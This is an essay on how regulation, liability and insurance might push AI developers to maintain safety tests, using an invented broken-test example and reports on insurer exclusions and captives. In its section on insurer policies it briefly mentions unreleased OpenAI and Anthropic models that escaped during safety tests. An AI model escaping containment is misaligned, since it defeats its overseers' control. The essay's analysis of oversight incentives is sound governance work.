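A law can help the people who do this work before anyone enforces it. Deng and colleagues found that staff working on responsible AI often cite existing or expected regulation to win support from managers, presenting the work as a condition for selling in a regulated market rather than an optional ethical exercise. Staff have used data protection law and the rules for finance and healthcare this way, as well as the EU AI Act while it was still pending. The argument works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments.

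According to the review, the prospect of regulation has often led companies to write internal policies, create specialist roles and set aside money. This gets around the engineer's incentive problem, because when the legal department wants evidence by a certain date, a manager has to give somebody time to produce it.

New policies and roles don't necessarily mean anyone repaired a test. The effect of regulation also depends on managers believing the rules will come into force. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, anyone who had won a budget by citing the old deadline lost part of their argument.

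### Paperwork, candour and small companies

Critics worry that companies will produce documents without changing their practices. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and point to earlier cases. American employers responded to anti-discrimination law with new personnel procedures, and courts could treat these as evidence of good faith even when little else had changed. Legal scholars later saw the same pattern in privacy law. An open letter that Uuk summarises similarly criticises the EU's rules for advanced AI, whose most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

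Supporters can reply that documents give regulators something to check. The AI Office can run its own evaluations of a model and order corrections. The code requires companies to list each time they did not follow their frameworks, and Illinois will require outside audits. But these audits may cover only procedures, as audits for an ISO 42001 certificate do. Deng and colleagues suggest requiring companies to show how they acted on the risks they identified. For upkeep, that could mean a dated list of known faults, each with its repair or the reason for waiting.

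Penalties may also make incident logs less candid. Employees already have reasons not to report, and companies fear lawsuits. New York's fines add to these pressures, because an event's classification now decides whether a 72-hour deadline applies. A cautious lawyer might tell staff to avoid the phrase "loss of control" in their notes. Wei and Heim point out that regulators can have bad incentives too, since receiving many reports may make them look ineffective.

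The laws partly address the fear of punishment. Under the EU's code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California's reports go to its emergency services office, while the attorney general brings any lawsuits, a weaker version of the separation between NASA and the FAA. New York's reports go to an office inside its financial regulator. None of these laws requires companies to report every near miss, so a company could still record near misses without automatically facing a reporting deadline.

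The main objection to applying these rules to small companies is the cost of compliance. Each rule has its own forms and deadlines, and startups already find it harder to get support for responsible AI work. Most of the heavier duties in California and New York apply only above $500 million in revenue, and the EU's code lets smaller companies file less detailed reports. These exemptions make the objection much weaker, but they leave a gap, because a broken test at a small company can do as much damage as one at a large company if their models are equally capable, and the small company may have nobody assigned to maintain the test.

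## Can insurers make this work pay?

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to check a safety test that a regulator's inspector may never look at. Insurers cover a customer's possible losses in return for a regular premium. If they can make those losses rarer after selling the policy, they keep the money they would have paid out in claims.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the ways insurers try to get customers to reduce risk. An insurer can charge careful customers less, require certain precautions as a condition of cover, inspect, give advice, or refuse to insure a customer. It can also make the customer pay part of each loss, and refuse to pay anything if the customer broke the policy's terms. Some insurers also fund safety research. American car insurers were testing how well cars protect people in crashes long before the government's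 road safety agency did.

Factory owners who insured their steam boilers were mainly buying inspections. Boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, killing people working nearby. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, sold factory owners a policy with regular inspections. The inspectors worked only on upkeep and had no production targets to meet, and the factory's managers had no say in their promotion. Explosions later became much rarer, but better steel and state boiler laws also helped, so it is hard to say how much the insurers contributed.

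### What insurance does to the example

In the invented example, the broken test costs the company an expected $40,000 a year. Suppose the company insures its $2 million share, and the insurer sets the premium without knowing about the test. Leaving the test broken now costs the company nothing. Before it was insured, the company would have paid $30,000 for the repair, though not $60,000. Now it won't pay even $30,000. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

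If the insurer finds the fault and charges exactly what it expects to lose, the premium rises by $40,000 a year until the company repairs the test. This only restores the original incentive, so the company makes a $30,000 repair but not a $60,000 one. The other $48 million of harm still doesn't affect the premium, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes.

If courts made the company bear $5 million of the harm instead of $2 million, the fault would add $100,000 to the premium, and the $60,000 repair would be worth making.

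| Situation | Yearly cost of leaving the test broken | $30,000 repair? | $60,000 repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, company bears $2 million | $40,000 | Yes | No |
| Insurance at a price that ignores the fault | $0 | No | No |
| Insurance at a price that reflects the fault | $40,000 | Yes | No |
| The same, but company bears $5 million | $100,000 | Yes | Yes |

Careless pricing can also undo pressure from elsewhere. When a large customer threatened to leave, the broken test cost the company $90,000 a year, including $40,000 in expected losses from an incident. If an insurer covers those losses without charging more for the broken test, the company's cost falls to $50,000 a year, which is too little to justify the repair.

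A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, restores some of the incentive. With a deductible of $500,000, the company expects to lose $10,000 a year, still less than the price of the cheap repair. The deductible would have to exceed $1.5 million, three-quarters of the loss, before the company's expected loss was more than that price. According to Trout, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is simply an absence of insurance. This example supports their argument, but Trout replies that even small deductibles can have a surprisingly large effect on behaviour.

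Real insurers charge more than the expected loss to cover staff and profit. Trout says they typically aim to pay out 40–60% of premiums in claims. If the insurer added the same margin to its charge for the broken test, the premium would rise by $67,000 to $100,000, and even the $60,000 repair would save the company money. But the margin helps only if the company needs the cover, because a company that could do without insurance might well refuse to pay $67,000 a year to get rid of a $40,000 risk.

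### Why liability comes first

Insurance therefore mostly passes on pressure that courts, regulators and customers create. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) criticised a draft report for California, arguing that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their decisions unless the law makes them liable.

Cyber insurance began after California passed a law in 2002 that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their data. Victims could then sue, and companies wanted help with the bills. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study that put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, more than it spent on investigating the breach.

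Lawmakers have done little to strengthen liability for AI. Before SB 53, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. SB 53 doesn't focus on liability, as Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Ordinary law still applies, though, and AI companies may be more exposed to it than social media companies were. The American law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post may protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content, according to a Moody's report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026.

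Liability also has to follow the harm closely, because an insurer can reduce claims by helping customers avoid blame for accidents as well as by helping them prevent accidents. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Similar advice would badly weaken an AI company's incident log. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and, for catastrophes, making developers liable whether or not they were careless, so that they gain nothing by hiding carelessness.

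Trout uses workers' compensation as a precedent. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. That timing is consistent with insurers having reduced injuries, but the Depression, the Second World War and new machinery may also have affected the rates, and Trout doesn't compare insured workplaces with uninsured ones.

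### When insurers add pressure of their own

An insurer can do more than pass on the law's pressure if it understands the risk better than its customer does. Suppose the company's managers put the yearly chance of an incident at 1%, so they expect to lose $20,000. An insurer with records from many companies might know that the chance is really 4%. It would charge $80,000 to cover the fault, and the managers would then find the $60,000 repair worthwhile.

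Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can do this. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to work out how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core. They expected it about once in every 400 years of running one reactor, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that share the risk, also inspects each site and can charge more for a worse one. Its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports, so they seem to reflect real differences between sites.

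An insurer will find it harder to know more about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models than the companies themselves do. Trout correctly argues that testing a live AI system is much cheaper than testing a reactor, but such tests, like AIUC's, don't show whether the company's private graders work.

Contracts that require cover also put pressure on companies. According to Trout, general liability and cyber policies are practically a condition of selling AI to large businesses. If the customer worth $500,000 a year insists on cover, and the insurer won't provide it until the company repairs the test, leaving the test broken costs the company $500,000 rather than $40,000. The insurer does the checking, but most of the pressure comes from the customer. Such requirements can also do damage when insurers withdraw cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers cut back terrorism cover, and Trout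 reports that major construction projects halted because bank loans often required it.

An insurer may also gain from a repair that no single customer would pay for. Trout's example is fire-resistant housing, which protects the neighbours as well as the owner. An insurer that covers the whole street therefore gains more from it than any one household. Suppose five AI companies use the same faulty test, and each expects to lose $40,000 a year because of it. None of them would pay $60,000 to repair it, but an insurer that covers all five would save $200,000.

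### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

Many large insurers spent these two years preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any claim arising from any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

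In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording that many American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three forms. CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage from a company's products and finished work.

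By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use the exclusion, but the rollout so far has been limited, according to the same article. In October, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers that exclusions were a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh makes its money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in the outcome.

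Insurers worry most about a single fault that affects thousands of customers at once. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in a widely used model. A developer's broken safety test could allow such a failure. An insurer that covers the developer's customers therefore has a reason to care about the test, but it has no contract with the developer that would let it ask about it.

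Specialist insurers have filled some of the gap. The German reinsurer Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, which would cover all the harm in the invented example. Armilla, a start-up, sells AI cover with the London insurance market Lloyd's, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Lloyd's also backs AIUC, which insures the companies it certifies.

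These policies leave gaps for a company whose models change every few months. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer can't explain. An unreleased model that escapes during a safety test, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did, could easily fall outside both kinds of policy.

### How the leading companies insure themselves

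The largest developers can't buy as much cover as they want. People told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person said the figure was much lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). All agreed that it was far too little to cover the lawsuits the company faced. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

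Anthropic made the same point to investors when it registered to sell shares in October 2026. Its filing warned that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk in these filings, but insurers and brokers say much the same.

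The companies therefore bear much of the risk themselves. Anthropic used some of its own money for a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Google and Microsoft already have captives, according to Trout.

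A captive avoids moral hazard because the loss stays within the group, but it also removes the outside inspector. In the example, a company with a captive again gains only $40,000 from a repair that costs $60,000. Large uninsured losses at least leave incentives intact. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion partly out of its own funds, so it has an obvious reason to check where its next batch of books comes from.

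Trout thinks existing policies cover most of the losses that AI has caused so far, so a smaller accident, such as one that cost a company $2 million, could well be insured. According to Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. An insurer that hasn't noticed it is covering AI can't charge a company more for neglecting a test, so the moral hazard row of the table may be the common case.

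### What underwriters ask for

Underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, have begun to request evidence. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) lists bias testing records, human oversight rules, evaluation results and model cards (short documents that describe a model and its limits). Some AI insurance policies also depend on simulations that estimate how often the model makes mistakes, which the Wall Street Journal calls a de facto audit.

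An evaluation result doesn't show whether a company maintains its tests, and a broken hacking test that makes a model look harmless might earn the company a lower premium. To learn about maintenance, underwriters would need to ask when somebody last checked the grader against answers known to be correct or incorrect, how many reported faults remain open, and what share of incidents gets logged.

A company's answers to its insurer can matter long after it buys the policy. Help Net Security's interview with David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps companies recover money from insurers, covers statements that become warranties, which are promises in the policy that an insurer can use to deny a claim. Suppose the company in the example tells its insurer that it checks every safety test twice a year, but it doesn't. After an incident, the insurer may refuse to pay the $2 million. The employee who signs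 the form therefore has a reason to ask the engineers whether the statement is true, and someone with something to lose hears about known gaps. The employee could instead promise the insurer less.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety report made under the White House accord to deny directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from personal liability. An executive who might lose a house over an ignored report has a far stronger reason to act than one whose company might lose $40,000. But the same threat also gives executives a reason to discourage people from writing reports.

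### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping insurers would reward good security with lower premiums, as fire insurers reward sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that this mostly didn't happen.

Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires and rarely checked the answers. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Insurers couldn't judge security well, so most set premiums by revenue and industry, and better security didn't make cover cheaper. They also lacked data, since many attacks went unreported and some insurers may have avoided collecting details that plaintiffs could later demand. A surge in ransomware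 claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise.

Trout thinks this account is out of date. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Trout also notes that the business is profitable. In 2017, the year of the enormous WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums. But profit shows that insurers predicted their total losses well and excluded the worst ones. It is weak evidence that their customers became more secure, and Trout concedes that it reveals little about how insurers price individual companies.

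The protections that insurers require are better evidence that insurers can change what companies do, because a company that wants cover has to install them. How much difference this made is uncertain, since banks, software companies and the attacks themselves also gave companies reasons to install them. Neither side cites a study that compares similar companies with and without cyber insurance.

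The cyber precedent is discouraging for routine safety work because an outside scan can detect that a server lacks an update, but not that a private grader accepts wrong answers or that nobody has audited a dataset. Trout notes that insurers also cope badly with losses that take years to appear. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to lawsuits decades later, when it was too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour. Faults in training data can cause similarly delayed losses, because a company may build several models on a dataset before anyone sues.

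### Insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can sometimes do a regulator's job better than the government. Setting safety standards and checking compliance takes information, and in some fields insurers are better able to collect it. They also have a financial reason to use it, whereas government regulators don't earn more for doing well, as Ben-Shahar and Logue point out in a shorter version for the Cato Institute.

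Abraham and Schwarcz are the leading sceptics. In Trout's summary, they and other critics describe insurers that fail to control moral hazard, charge too little to win customers, and encourage box-ticking or the hiding of information. Competition is an especially serious problem for upkeep, because an insurer that spent $20,000 inspecting a company's graders would have to recover the money in its premium, and a rival that skipped the inspection could charge less.

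The two sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm but disagree about when. Trout argues that insurers add least where customers are already watching, as with faulty products, and most with rare, severe accidents that hurt strangers, which customers don't watch for. But ordinary insurers exclude most catastrophes, and a developer that can use a captive, an insurer it owns, avoids outside scrutiny altogether.

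Trout therefore proposes a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own jointly. If they didn't form one voluntarily, the law would require them to buy cover. A dedicated insurer with few customers could afford to employ experts to inspect the graders, just as nuclear insurers can afford to send engineers into power plants. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though the research predates the job and AIUC didn't pay for it. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer that governments require audits, tests and incident reports directly instead of waiting another decade for insurers.

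Even a good mutual would check only some of the upkeep. Trout wants it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, so its inspectors would have good reason to check a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. They might skip the broken test in the example because only $50 million of harm is at stake.
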